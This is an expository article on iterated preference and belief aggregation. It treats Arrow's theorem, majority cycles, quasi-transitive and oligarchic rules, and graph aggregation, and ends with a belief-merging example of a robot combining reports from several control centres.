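# Iterated aggregation of preferences and beliefs, where each collective result is an input to the next round

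## What changes when a collective result is used again

Social choice theory is the study of how groups, such as electorates, courts and panels of experts, turn their members' opinions into one collective result. Its central tool is the aggregation rule, a function that takes a list of individual opinions and returns a single collective one. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its present form around 1950.

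Most of the theory concerns groups that choose once, such as a board that picks a site for its new office and never has to consult its collective opinion again. Many groups, though, take part in iterated aggregation, where the result of one round is an input to a later round. For example, a branch committee ranks candidates and sends the ranking to a national committee, which combines it with rankings from other branches. Similarly, a forecasting office blends several experts' estimates, and a ministry then blends the office's figure with figures from elsewhere.

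For a single choice, it is enough that some option is unbeaten, meaning that the group strictly prefers no other option to it. A later round needs more than an unbeaten option, because the earlier result becomes one more opinion to aggregate. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann (2003) argued in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* that classical social choice could ignore oddities in a collective preference as long as it yielded a choice, but that in iterated aggregation the result must also make sense as a new preference relation.

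### Relations, rankings and cycles

Suppose a town council is comparing three projects, a library (A), a park (B) and a swimming pool (C). A binary relation on these options is a set of ordered pairs of them. A R B means that the pair (A, B) is in the relation R. When R stands for preference, A R B is read as "A is at least as good as B". If R contains only (A, B) and (B, C), the library is at least as good as the park and the park is at least as good as the pool, but the library and the pool are not compared. The library is strictly preferred to the park if A R B holds and B R A does not, and the two tie if both hold.

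A relation R is transitive if x R z holds whenever x R y and y R z both hold. The two-pair relation above is not transitive, but adding (A, C) makes it transitive. A relation is total if it relates every pair of options in at least one direction, and each option to itself. A relation that is both total and transitive is called a total preorder. It is an ordinary ranking with ties allowed, such as library first, with park and pool tied behind it. Arrow took these two properties as his axioms for rational preference in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), and called a relation that satisfies both a weak ordering.

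Quasi-transitivity is looser than transitivity because it requires only strict preference to be transitive, and ties need not be transitive. Suppose the council strictly prefers the library to the pool, but rates the library level with the park and the park level with the pool. That relation is quasi-transitive. Acyclicity is looser still, and excludes only chains of strict preference that lead back to their starting point. If the council strictly prefers the library to the park and the park to the pool, but rates the library level with the pool, the relation is acyclic but not quasi-transitive.

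A total relation has three possible outcomes for each of the three pairs (one option wins, the other wins, or they tie), so there are 27 such relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states that 13 of them are total preorders, and the remaining counts follow from listing the cases.

| Total relation on A, B, C | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Total preorder | A beats B, A beats C, B and C tie | 13 |
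| Quasi-transitive, not a total preorder | A beats C, A and B tie, B and C tie | 6 |
| Acyclic, not quasi-transitive | A beats B, B beats C, A and C tie | 6 |
| Cyclic | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 2 |

As Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann report, the economist Amartya Sen proved that every non-empty selection from a finite set of options contains an unbeaten option if and only if the relation is acyclic. If there is no cycle, moving repeatedly from any option to one that beats it must end at an unbeaten option, because there are finitely many options. If there is a cycle, the options in it form a selection in which each one loses to another. So 25 of the 27 relations can be used to make choices, but only 13 are rankings like those the members submitted.

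### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

The best-known aggregation rule for rankings is pairwise majority voting. The group ranks x at least as high as y if at least as many members prefer x to y as prefer y to x. If two council members rank the projects A, B, C and a third member ranks them C, B, A, the collective ranking is A, B, C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule for a fixed set of individuals, so majority rule among two people is a different function from majority rule among three. This matters little for a single vote, but in iterated aggregation the number of inputs may change from round to round, and the group then needs a family of functions that are consistent with one another.

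Condorcet published the standard example of what can go wrong in 1785. Three voters rank the projects as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer the library to the park, voters 1 and 2 prefer the park to the pool, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the pool to the library. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so every option loses to another in the group's ranking, even though each voter ranks one option above the other two.

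How often cycles occur depends on the electorate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cycles become probable in large groups if all combinations of rankings are equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

Arrow asked whether some other rule would do better. In its modern form his theorem concerns five conditions on a rule for combining rankings:

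- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: for every such combination, the output is a total preorder.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the group does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's comparison of x and y depends only on how the voters compare x and y, whatever they think of other options.
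- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.

With two or more voters and more than two options, no rule meets all five. Endriss's lectures *Preference and Graph Aggregation* (2016) show how they conflict in a small example. Suppose every voter puts B either first or last, but the rule ranks A above B and B above C. If every voter then moves C above A and leaves B in place, independence keeps A above B and B above C in the group ranking. Transitivity then requires A above C, but Pareto requires C above A. The full proof builds on this contradiction to show that some voter must be a dictator.

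Social ordering is the condition that matters for iteration. Pairwise majority voting meets the other four conditions but fails this one. Arrow required it because communities choose repeatedly from a changing list of options. His three options were disarmament, cold war and hot war, and he expected some of them to be unavailable at times. A rational community would therefore rank all the options once and then choose the highest-ranked one available each time. This reuses the ranking to make choices but does not feed it into another vote. However, Arrow required the collective ranking to satisfy the same two axioms as the individual rankings, so it could already serve as an input to a second vote.

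The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had attributed to groups a property that belongs to individuals. The objection has some force for a group that chooses only once, since a council that can agree on a project has no obvious need for a ranking. It is much weaker when the council's result goes to another committee whose procedure accepts only rankings.

Arrow later defended the condition by arguing that transitivity makes the final choice independent of the path taken to it. In 1973 Charles Plott developed this idea for groups that divide the options into batches, choose from each batch, and then choose among the survivors. With Condorcet's three voters, the winner depends on the batches. If they first compare the library with the park and the park with the pool, the library and the park survive, and the library wins the final. If they first compare the library with the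 pool and the park with the pool, the pool and the park survive, and the park wins.

### What a reusable result requires

The first requirement is closure: the output must be the same kind of object as the inputs, so that the rule can take it in again. Researchers on belief revision, the logic of changing one's mind, call this the principle of categorical matching. Endriss treats it one property at a time and calls it collective rationality. A rule is collectively rational for a property if the output has the property whenever all the inputs have it. Condorcet's cycle shows that majority rule is not collectively rational for transitivity. Other properties can also be lost. If three colleagues each name a different person to stand in for their absent chair, every individual answer contains a name, but no name has a majority. The collective answer is therefore blank, and the department has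 no name to enter on a form that asks for its nominee.

Closure can also hold in one round and fail in the next. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority voting among an odd number of such voters always produces a ranking. Now suppose two committees of such voters, each with an odd number of members, send their rankings to a joint meeting where each committee counts as one voter. The options are ordered park, pool, library along the line. One committee ranks them pool, library, park, and the other ranks them park, pool, library. Both prefer the pool to the library, but they disagree on the other two pairs. The joint result therefore places the pool strictly above the library while both tie with the park, which is quasi-transitive but not a ranking.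 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this pair of rankings as a warning about even numbers of voters, and staged procedures can easily produce an even number of inputs.

A group can restore closure by using a different rule or by allowing a wider class of inputs from the start. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann do the latter, using belief states that record conflicts.

The second requirement is that a mark must mean the same thing in the output as it does in an input. Ties are usually where this fails. A person who ranks two options equally is ordinarily indifferent between them. A group may rank them equally because all its members are indifferent, or because they are in conflict, with half strongly favouring one option and half the other. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann illustrate the difference with a group choosing a film to borrow. A passer-by's preference can reasonably settle the choice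 if nobody minds which of two films they watch, but it is a poor reason to override half the group if the members are already divided. Someone who hears only that the group ranked the films equally cannot know which situation this is, and will probably assume indifference because that is what a tie from one person would have meant.

The third requirement is that the result not depend on order or grouping. Plott's batches divide up the options, but iterated aggregation usually divides up the people as well. The question is then whether combining opinions within subgroups and then combining the subgroups' results (staged aggregation) gives the same result as combining all the original opinions at once (flat aggregation). Three algebraic properties make the requirement exact. The notation a∘b means the combination of two inputs, a and b.

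- *Idempotence*: a∘a = a. Combining an input with itself changes nothing. Adding up shopping lists fails here. If two flatmates forward the same list, the household buys twice the milk.
- *Commutativity*: a∘b = b∘a. The order of arrival does not matter. A habit of booking whichever restaurant the last caller asked for fails here.
- *Associativity*: (a∘b)∘c = a∘(b∘c). The grouping does not matter. Plain averaging fails here, even though it has the other two properties.

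Averaging in stages can change the result, which is easy to overlook. Three friends view a flat and rate it 2, 6 and 10 out of ten, for an average of 6. If the first two average their scores to 4 before meeting the third, averaging that 4 with the 10 gives 7. If the last two confer first, their 8 averaged with the 2 gives 5. The friends can fix this by also reporting how many people each score represents. If the first two report "4, from two people", the group can count the 4 twice, and the average of 4, 4 and 10 is 6.

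Provenance is a record, kept with a result, of which sources support it and with what rank or weight. Some provenance is necessary whenever the number of supporters matters. If an operation is idempotent and associative, then a∘a∘b equals a∘b, so two people for the library and one for the park give the same result as one for each. No such operation on opinions alone can carry out a majority vote. A group should not always ignore repetition, however. One report that arrives by two routes should count once, to avoid double counting, but two people who reached the same view separately may well deserve to count as two. The opinions are identical in both cases, so the group needs their provenance to distinguish them.

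A rule can meet the first and third requirements and still fail the second. One example is the intersection rule, under which people submit partial orders (rankings that may leave some pairs uncompared) and the group keeps only the comparisons that every member makes. Endriss notes that Arrow's impossibility theorem does not hold for partial orders because this rule has the properties Arrow asked for. The output is again a partial order, and repeating, reordering or regrouping the inputs does not change it. But a gap in the group's result may mean that its members hold opposite views, while a gap in one person's submission means that the person has not compared the two options. The rule can also leave few comparisons in the result, since one dissenter is enough to delete a comparison.

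### Preferences, judgments, likelihoods and probabilities

The formal definitions still hold if R ranks hypotheses by likelihood instead of options by preference. A R B then means "A is at least as likely as B", and equal likelihood replaces indifference. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to likelihood orderings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and also to a single person reconciling several criteria. The encyclopedia's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* covers both yes-or-no judgments by groups such as city councils and the conflicting sensor readings that artificial intelligence researchers try to combine.

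In each of these cases, an individual opinion consists of many small answers that together must satisfy a coherence condition. The condition is transitivity for preferences and likelihood orderings, logical consistency for yes-or-no judgments, and, for probabilities, the rule that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities sum to one. A rule that aggregates each answer separately may produce a collective result that violates the condition, as can happen with pairwise majority voting on rankings and majority voting on separate propositions. Even a rule that preserves coherence reduces many opinions to one, and may discard information that a later round needs.

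With probabilities, the second difficulty can arise without the first. If each forecaster's probabilities sum to one, their averages do too, so closure is guaranteed. But the averages still depend on how the forecasters are grouped, as the friends' scores did. A collective probability of 50 per cent may come from ten forecasters who each put the probability at 50 per cent, or from five who are certain of yes and five who are certain of no.

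## A committee that passes its ranking to another committee

Suppose a party branch ranks three candidates for a seat and sends the result to a regional committee, which treats it as one ballot among several. If the branch uses pairwise majority voting, the result may be a cycle instead of a ranking, and by Arrow's theorem any rule that always returns a ranking must break one of his other conditions. Around 1970, economists asked whether a group could manage with something looser than a ranking. A group that chooses only once can, though with drawbacks, but there are further problems when the group's result becomes a ballot in another vote.

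### How much transitivity a choice needs

In 1963 Arrow defended transitivity as a way to keep the final choice independent of the path taken to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not develop the idea, and Plott later gave it a definition. Let c(A) stand for the options that a group chooses from a menu A. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, write path independence as follows:

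c(A ∪ B) = c(c(A) ∪ B)

The group can choose from menus A and B at once, or it can first cut A down to the options it would choose from A alone and then choose from those together with B. Both procedures must give the same result for every pair of menus.

Plott showed that quasi-transitivity is enough to make the final choice independent of the order in which options are considered. Suppose a council strictly prefers a library to a swimming pool and ranks a park equal to each. From all three projects, it chooses the library and the park, because it prefers no other project to either. It ends with the same two whichever pair it considers first.

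Even if the council's preference is acyclic, its choice may depend on the order in which it compares the projects. Suppose it strictly prefers the library to the park and the park to the pool, but is indifferent between the library and the pool. From all three, it chooses the library alone. If it compares the library with the park first, the park drops out, and the library then ties with the pool because the only project that beats the pool has been eliminated.

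Quasi-transitivity prevents this. If some option beats y, the group can move from y to successively better options until it reaches one that nothing beats. Strict preference is transitive, so that option also beats y directly. It survives every earlier batch and therefore remains to eliminate y at the end.

### Vetoes

In 1969 Sen proved that a rule can meet Arrow's other conditions if its output only has to be quasi-transitive. The Pareto rule is an example. It ranks x above y when every voter ranks x at least as high as y and at least one voter ranks x higher. If neither option ranks above the other by this test, they tie.

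To check that the rule's output is quasi-transitive, suppose it puts x above y and y above z. Then every voter ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, and therefore x at least as high as z. Some voter also ranks x strictly above y, and so strictly above z. The rule therefore puts x above z. This argument requires the voters' rankings to be fully transitive, including ties.

The Pareto rule gives every voter a veto. If nineteen members of a committee prefer a to b and one prefers b to a, the result is a tie. Sen remarked that people would not generally find the rule he had constructed attractive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every rule that keeps Arrow's other conditions and returns quasi-transitive preferences is what he called a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of a single deputy to block business in the old Polish parliament. Under such a rule, some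 group of voters, the oligarchs, can impose any strict preference they all share, and the collective preference never goes against the strict preference of any one of them. Arrow's dictator is an oligarchy with one member. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, Gibbard was a student at the time, and the result first appeared in his term paper for a seminar that Arrow, Sen and the philosopher John Rawls taught at Harvard in 1968–69.

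A group can choose from more rules if it requires only that its collective preference have no cycles, but how many more depends on the numbers of members and options. Suppose nine members rank three candidates, and one candidate beats another only if at least seven members prefer it. A cycle through three candidates has three steps, and no member's ranking can agree with more than two of them. The nine members therefore supply at most 18 votes across the three steps, so at least one step has six votes or fewer and fails. This rule never produces a cycle, and it gives no member a veto.

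With nine candidates, the same committee needs unanimity to rule out cycles. Suppose the first member ranks the candidates from 1 to 9, the second ranks them from 2 to 9 and then 1, and so on. Eight of the nine members then prefer 1 to 2, eight prefer 2 to 3, and so on, up to the eight who prefer 9 to 1. If any eight members could override the ninth, the group's preference would be cyclic. When there are at least as many candidates as members, a rule that avoids cycles must therefore let some member block at least one comparison alone. Kretz and Puppe count the 1972 work of Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein, along with that of Sen and Gibbard, among the studies that found limited possibilities of this kind.

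The seven-vote rule suits staged procedures because the proof that it avoids cycles uses only the fact that no ballot agrees with every step of a cycle, which is true of any acyclic ballot. A branch can therefore send its acyclic result to the regional committee, and a similar rule there will again avoid cycles. But with three candidates, the threshold must exceed two-thirds of the ballots. A regional committee with three branches must then require all three to agree, which gives each branch a veto even though no individual member had one.

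### Three rounds with five voters

Gibbard's theorem and the proof for the Pareto rule both assume that voters submit full rankings. That assumption fails once a quasi-transitive result is used as a ballot. The example below uses the Pareto rule throughout.

In the first round, a branch has two voters. One ranks the candidates a, c, b, and the other ranks them b, a, c. Both put a above c, so the branch does too. They disagree about a and b, and about b and c, so those pairs tie. The result is quasi-transitive, since it contains only one strict comparison.

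In the second round, a newcomer who ranks the candidates c, b, a joins, and the group combines this ranking with the branch's result. The branch and the newcomer disagree about a and c, so that pair ties. The branch has ties on the other two pairs, so the newcomer's ranking decides them, putting c over b and b over a. The combined result violates quasi-transitivity, which would require c over a instead of a tie.

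In the third round, the group combines its new result with that of a second branch, whose two voters have the same rankings as those in the first. The second branch puts a over c, which breaks the tie between them in the group's result. It ties the other two pairs, so c stays over b and b stays over a. The final result is a cycle, with a over c, c over b and b over a.

| | a and b | b and c | a and c |
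|---|---|---|---|
| First branch | tie | tie | a over c |
| Newcomer | b over a | c over b | c over a |
| First branch with newcomer | b over a | c over b | tie |
| Second branch | tie | tie | a over c |
| Final staged result | b over a | c over b | a over c |
| All five voters at once | tie | tie | tie |

Flat aggregation of the five rankings ties every pair, because someone objects to every strict comparison. The four branch voters prefer a to c but the newcomer does not, and the branch voters are evenly divided on the other two pairs. In the staged result, each of the five voters loses a veto. Placing a over c overrides the newcomer, c over b overrides the two voters who rank b first, and b over a overrides the two who rank a first. Pairwise majority voting among the five would have produced the same cycle, by four votes to one for a over c and three to two for each of the other comparisons,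 so a party that adopted the Pareto rule to avoid majority cycles would still have ended up with one.

The order also matters. If the two branches combine their results before the newcomer arrives, their combined result is the same as each branch's own, because the Pareto rule is idempotent. Adding the newcomer then gives c over b and b over a, with a and c tied. The rule is commutative but not associative, so the same five ballots can produce a complete tie, an acyclic preference or a cycle, depending on how the party groups them.

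The quasi-transitivity proof fails in the second round because the branch ranks c level with b and b level with a, but does not rank c at least as high as a. A single person's ties would not normally behave like this. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann observe that someone who enjoys plums and mangoes equally, and mangoes and peaches equally, presumably enjoys plums and peaches equally too. They prove that if a total relation is quasi-transitive but not transitive, its ties are not transitive either, and they doubt that such a relation can easily be understood as preference and indifference.

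The branch ties a and b because one voter prefers a and the other prefers b, but the tie counts as indifference in the next round. Like the passer-by in Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann's film example, the newcomer settles disputes between people who are already divided, first over a and b and then over b and c. The second branch then settles the dispute that the newcomer started over a and c.

The regional committee cannot always tell when a tie hides a disagreement. A careful committee might have guessed it from the first branch's ties, because they were not transitive. But if two voters rank the candidates a, b, c and c, b, a, they disagree about every pair, and the Pareto rule gives them a three-way tie. Two voters who are indifferent among all three candidates also produce a three-way tie, so the regional committee receives identical ballots in the two cases. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann trace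 the difficulty to the requirement that the relation be total. In their example, a couple is choosing a restaurant, and one prefers Italian food while the other prefers Indian. A total relation can represent only a strict preference for one of the two or indifference between them, and neither describes a disagreement.

A party that must use total relations can require strict unanimity, so that x beats y only if every ballot ranks x strictly higher. Kretz and Puppe point out that this rule returns quasi-transitive preferences even when its inputs are only quasi-transitive. In the example, it ties every pair as soon as the newcomer joins, and the second branch cannot undo any of those ties. How the voters are grouped makes no difference, because a strict comparison survives only if every original voter made it. But the rule achieves this by treating indifference as an objection, so if 99 members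 prefer a to b and one is indifferent, the result is a tie. Later rounds can remove strict comparisons but never restore them, so a long chain of committees is likely to end with very few.

### Which properties survive which rules

Endriss and Grandi, in *Graph Aggregation*, study this kind of problem for relations in general. They represent a relation as a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between some of them. An arrow from x to y may mean that x is at least as good as y, that argument x attacks argument y, or that person x influences person y. Each member submits a graph on the same points, and a rule returns one collective graph. They ask which rules preserve which properties of the members' graphs.

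The answers are clearest for quota rules. A uniform quota rule keeps an arrow if at least q of the n members include it, where q is the same for every arrow. Setting q to n gives the intersection rule, and setting it to 1 gives the union rule, which keeps every arrow that any member includes. The table omits the two trivial quotas, under which the collective graph always has every arrow or always has none.

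| Property | Meaning | Uniform quota rules that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Every point has an arrow to itself | All |
| Symmetry | Every arrow has a partner in the opposite direction | All |
| Completeness | Any two points have an arrow in at least one direction | Those with a quota of at most half the members, rounded up |
| Transitivity | Arrows from x to y and from y to z come with one from x to z | Intersection only, with three or more points |
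| Seriality | Every point has an arrow leaving it | Union only, with at least as many points as members |
| Connectedness | If x has arrows to y and z, there is an arrow between y and z | None, with three or more points |

An earlier version of Endriss and Grandi's *Graph Aggregation* gives a short proof for transitivity. Suppose five members use a quota of three. Two members include arrows from x to y, from y to z and from x to z. A third includes only the arrow from x to y, a fourth only the one from y to z, and the fifth includes none. All five graphs are transitive. The arrows from x to y and from y to z have three supporters each and are kept, but the arrow from x to z has only two and is dropped, so the collective graph is not transitive. The same construction works for any quota below n. Since completeness needs a quota of about half the members and transitivity needs a quota of all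 of them, no quota rule of this kind can guarantee that a group of two or more returns a ranking.

Their main theorems cover a much wider class of rules that meet three conditions:

- *Unanimity*: the collective graph contains every arrow that all members include.
- *Groundedness*: it contains no arrow that nobody includes.
- *Independence*: whether it contains an arrow depends only on which members include that arrow.

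Under such a rule, each arrow has winning coalitions, which are the sets of members whose support puts the arrow in the collective graph. The rule must preserve a given property, and Endriss and Grandi work out what that property implies about these coalitions. They identify three features that a property can have, and each is used for a different purpose in the proof.

A property is *contagious* if, given certain other arrows, including one arrow means a neighbouring one must be included too, and such links run through the whole graph. Transitivity is contagious because, if there is an arrow from y to z, adding one from x to y requires one from x to z. The same coalitions therefore win for every pair of distinct points.

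A property is *implicative* if two arrows can together force a third. Suppose one winning coalition supports the arrow from x to y and another supports the arrow from y to z. Members of both coalitions must then support the arrow from x to z, but nobody else has to. The collective graph contains the first two arrows, so by transitivity it must also contain the third. The members common to both coalitions must therefore be a winning coalition too. A similar argument proves that adding members to a winning coalition leaves it winning.

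A property is *disjunctive* if it can require at least one of two arrows, as completeness does. If one part of the group ranks x above y and the rest rank y above x, the collective graph must contain an arrow between x and y, so one side or the other is a winning coalition.

If a property is contagious and implicative, and there are at least three points, the members common to all the winning coalitions form a winning coalition. These members are oligarchs, and apart from arrows from a point to itself, the collective graph contains exactly the arrows that all of them include. If the property is also disjunctive, the oligarchy has only one member. To see why, suppose a winning coalition of two or more is split into two parts. Either the first part wins or everyone outside it does. In the second case, the other part also wins, because it is the intersection of two winning coalitions. One part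 therefore always wins, and repeating the split leads to a single member who wins alone. Arrow's theorem follows because transitivity is contagious and implicative and completeness is disjunctive. Connectedness has all three features, so it forces a dictatorship by itself.

The oligarchy theorem is more relevant to iterated aggregation than Gibbard's, because it does not require complete rankings as inputs. If arrows stand for strict preference, a quasi-transitive relation becomes a transitive graph. If a party wants such graphs at every level, and wants each strict comparison to depend only on who makes it, the only rules left are those that keep the comparisons a fixed group makes unanimously. Strict unanimity is one such rule, in which every member is an oligarch. The Pareto rule fails the independence condition, because whether it ranks x over y also depends on whether the members who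 do not prefer x are indifferent or opposed. The theorem therefore does not apply to the Pareto rule, but that rule also fails to preserve quasi-transitivity from one round to the next.

Rules that give up independence altogether can guarantee a ranking. One such rule returns the submitted ranking closest to the majority's view. Another searches for the ranking with the smallest total distance from the submitted ones, but Endriss and Grandi warn that such searches typically take too much computation. The Borda count is easier to compute. With three candidates, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third, with tied candidates sharing their points. The totals determine the ranking.

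The Borda count meets the closure requirement, but its result can still depend on how voters are grouped. In the five-voter example, candidate a gets six points under flat aggregation, b five and c four. Each branch separately also ranks the candidates a, b, c. If the newcomer's ranking is first combined with one branch's, the two opposite rankings produce a three-way tie, which the other branch then breaks, making the final ranking a, b, c. If the two branches combine first, their joint ranking counts as a single ballot and the newcomer's ballot cancels it, leaving a three-way tie. The Borda count guarantees a ranking, but that ranking does not record that four people stood behind the branches' joint ballot and one behind the newcomer's.

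### When a choice is enough

The reply that a group needs only to choose, not to rank, holds if the branch makes the final decision. As Kretz and Puppe note, Arrow acknowledged that the ability to choose would be sufficient. The first branch in the example can nominate either a or b, since nothing beats either of them, and the intransitive ties do no harm.

The case for requiring path independence depends on whether the list of options is settled. Kretz and Puppe give an example with seven voters who use the Borda count. Two rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them c, a, b, and three rank them b, c, a. Candidate b wins with eight points, against seven for c and six for a. If c withdraws, a beats b by four votes to three. A group can accept this reversal if it will certainly choose from all three candidates, but it needs path independence if it expects withdrawals or draws up a shortlist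 in stages. A quasi-transitive preference is enough to guarantee path independence.

If another committee will combine the choices, the reply needs a further argument. Instead of a ranking, a branch could send a list of what it would choose from every possible menu. Kretz and Puppe study which rules can combine such lists when the group's list must meet the same consistency conditions as the members' lists, as repeated use requires. They assume unanimity and a strong form of independence, under which the group's decision on whether to choose x from a menu depends only on which members would choose x from that menu, and extra support never counts against x. If the choices must also come from a single acyclic preference, only dictatorships satisfy all the conditions.

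They concede that their independence condition is strong, and it excludes the strict-unanimity rule. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Strict unanimity leaves all three unbeaten. If the second voter switches to c, a, b, both voters prefer a to b, so b drops out, even though neither would have chosen b from the full list before or after the change. The theorem therefore does not rule out using strict unanimity to pass on quasi-transitive preferences.

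Kretz and Puppe find that oligarchies become possible if the lists need only be path independent. In an oligarchy, the group may choose any option that at least one oligarch would choose. If every member is an oligarch, the group's choices from each menu are the union of the members' choices, so the party gets the same result whether it combines the lists at once or in stages. These choices need not reflect any single preference. If one voter ranks the candidates a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a, the group may choose b from {a, b} or {b, c}, but only a or c from {a, b, c}.

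Under this rule, the five voters in the three-round example never produce a cycle. Once the newcomer joins the first branch, every candidate is an acceptable choice from every menu, and the second branch cannot change that. The regional committee receives a consistent list that does not depend on grouping, but the list does not help it select a nominee.

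## A robot informed by several control centres

The party committees' problem arose because a tie on a branch's ballot could mean either indifference or disagreement. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann designed a form of collective opinion that distinguishes the two, and illustrate it with a robot that controls a spaceship. Several communication centres on Earth send the robot information about its surroundings and its tasks. Each centre has its own sources, such as satellites and human experts, some of which are more reliable than others. It combines their beliefs and sends the robot the result.

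The centres could instead forward all their original beliefs to one office, which would combine them in a single step, but the robot would have to wait for the result, and it may need to act quickly. If each centre reports directly, the robot can act on whatever has arrived so far, and if a report is lost, it misses only that centre's information. Direct reporting makes aggregation harder, because each report is already an aggregate and the reports arrive at different times. The robot must end with the same beliefs whatever order they arrive in.

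### Layers of possible worlds

A possible world is a complete description of how things might be. If the only questions are whether each of two systems has failed, there are four possible worlds. Let a → b mean that there is some reason to consider world a strictly more likely than world b. Each pair of worlds then has four possible entries:

- a → b only: a is more likely.
- b → a only: b is more likely.
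- Neither arrow: there is no reason to consider either one more likely. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann call this agnosticism.
- Both arrows: there are reasons both ways, so a and b are in conflict.

Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann define a belief state as a set of such arrows that is transitive and modular. It is modular if, whenever a → b, every other world c satisfies a → c or c → b, meaning that c is below a or above b. This rules out the case where a → b is the only arrow among three worlds, because c would then be level with both a and b although a is above b. The council that preferred the library to the pool but ranked the park equal to each had this kind of preference. Endriss and Grandi list the same condition as negative transitivity, because it is equivalent to saying that if there is no arrow from a to c and none from c to b, there is none from a to b.

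When the arrows are transitive, agnosticism is transitive if and only if the arrows are modular. Suppose the arrows are modular and c is level with both a and b. An arrow from a to b would require a → c or c → b, and neither exists. The same argument excludes an arrow from b to a, so a and b are level. Conversely, suppose modularity fails, so that a → b holds but neither a → c nor c → b does. By transitivity, b → c would give a → c, and c → a would give c → b, so neither b → c nor c → a can hold. Therefore c is level with both a and b, but a and b are not level with each other.

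A representation theorem shows that the worlds in any belief state fall into ordered layers. Every world in a higher layer has an arrow to every world in a lower one, and no arrows go from lower layers to higher ones. Each layer is either agnostic, with no arrows inside it, or in conflict, with arrows in both directions between all its members. An ordinary ranking with ties is a belief state in which every layer is agnostic. With three worlds, there are 13 such rankings. Ignoring arrows from a world to itself, conflict adds seven more belief states: one with all three worlds in conflict, and six with two worlds in conflict and the third above or below them.

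If a centre copied in an outside ranking whose arrows mean "at least as good as", without changing the arrows, every tie would become a conflict.

The robot can still make decisions when its beliefs contain conflicts, because there is always a highest layer. For example, to find out what to expect if the feedback system has crashed, it looks at the worlds with a crash in the highest layer that contains any. If they all include an overload, it expects an overload. If only some do, it has no answer, but the layer shows whether its sources disagree or give no information about an overload.

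### How a centre combines its sources

Each centre ranks its sources by credibility, and several sources may share a rank. It then combines their belief states in two steps:

1. For each pair of worlds, find the highest rank at which any source has an opinion about that pair. Keep every arrow that sources of this rank have between the two worlds, and ignore all lower-ranked sources.
2. Take the transitive closure. Wherever a chain of arrows leads from one world to another, add a direct arrow between them.

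A higher-ranked source overrides those below it, but if it is agnostic about a pair, the next rank decides. If sources of equal rank disagree, both arrows remain, which marks a conflict. If a higher-ranked source is itself in conflict about a pair, lower-ranked sources cannot settle it.

The first step always gives a modular set of arrows, but not always a transitive one. The second step, taking the transitive closure, restores transitivity and keeps modularity. Suppose a chain leads from a to b, and its first arrow is a → d. For any other world c, modularity gives a → c or c → d. In the first case the closure contains a → c, and in the second it contains c → b, because c reaches b through the rest of the chain. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann prove that any arrow the closure adds belongs to a conflict, so it never creates a new one-way opinion. If all the sources have different ranks, the closure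 adds no arrows.

Their running example begins when the robot loses contact with an automatic feedback system, which had been confirming that its data were reaching Earth. If the feedback system has crashed, the robot should keep sending. If the data retrieval system is overloaded, it should stop. In fact the feedback computer has hung and there is no overload. The robot asks a centre, which consults three people:

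- The programmer wrote the feedback software and believes it cannot fail, so she blames an overload.
- The manager has out-of-date information that the feedback system is working, and the engineer who sold her the system told her that overloads never happen. She has no idea what to expect if either system has failed.
- The technician knows that the feedback system has crashed but does not know whether there is an overload. She has no opinion about what would have happened without the crash.

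| Source | Most likely | Next | Next | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | overload only | no fault | crash only | crash and overload |
| Manager | no fault | the other three, level | | |
| Technician | crash only, crash and overload, level | no fault, overload only, level | | |

Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann write that the programmer admits a crash could ripple through the system and cause an overload, which suggests that her last two places should be "crash and overload" followed by "crash only". The results they report require the opposite order, so the table uses that.

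The centre's conclusion depends on how it ranks the three people:

| Credibility | Combined beliefs, most likely first |
|---|---|
| All equal | All four worlds in conflict |
| Technician, then manager, then programmer | crash only; crash and overload; no fault; overload only |
| Technician, then manager and programmer equally | crash only; crash and overload; no fault and overload only in conflict |

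If all three are equally credible, the programmer's arrows lead from "overload only" down to "crash and overload", and the technician has an arrow directly back. Every world is then part of a cycle, so the closure puts all four in conflict. The robot can tell that its sources disagree, but it can't tell from the result whether to keep sending.

If the technician outranks the manager, who outranks the programmer, the technician places both worlds with a crash above both without one. The manager then places "no fault" above "overload only". Neither of them has an opinion on whether the crash came with an overload, so the programmer ranks the two worlds with a crash. The robot correctly concludes that the feedback system has crashed and there is no overload, so it keeps sending.

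The manager and the programmer disagree about what would be happening if the feedback system were working. If they are equally credible, the combined beliefs contain that conflict in their lowest layer. The robot still reaches the right conclusion about the actual state of the system, because the technician ranks both disputed worlds below the worlds with a crash.

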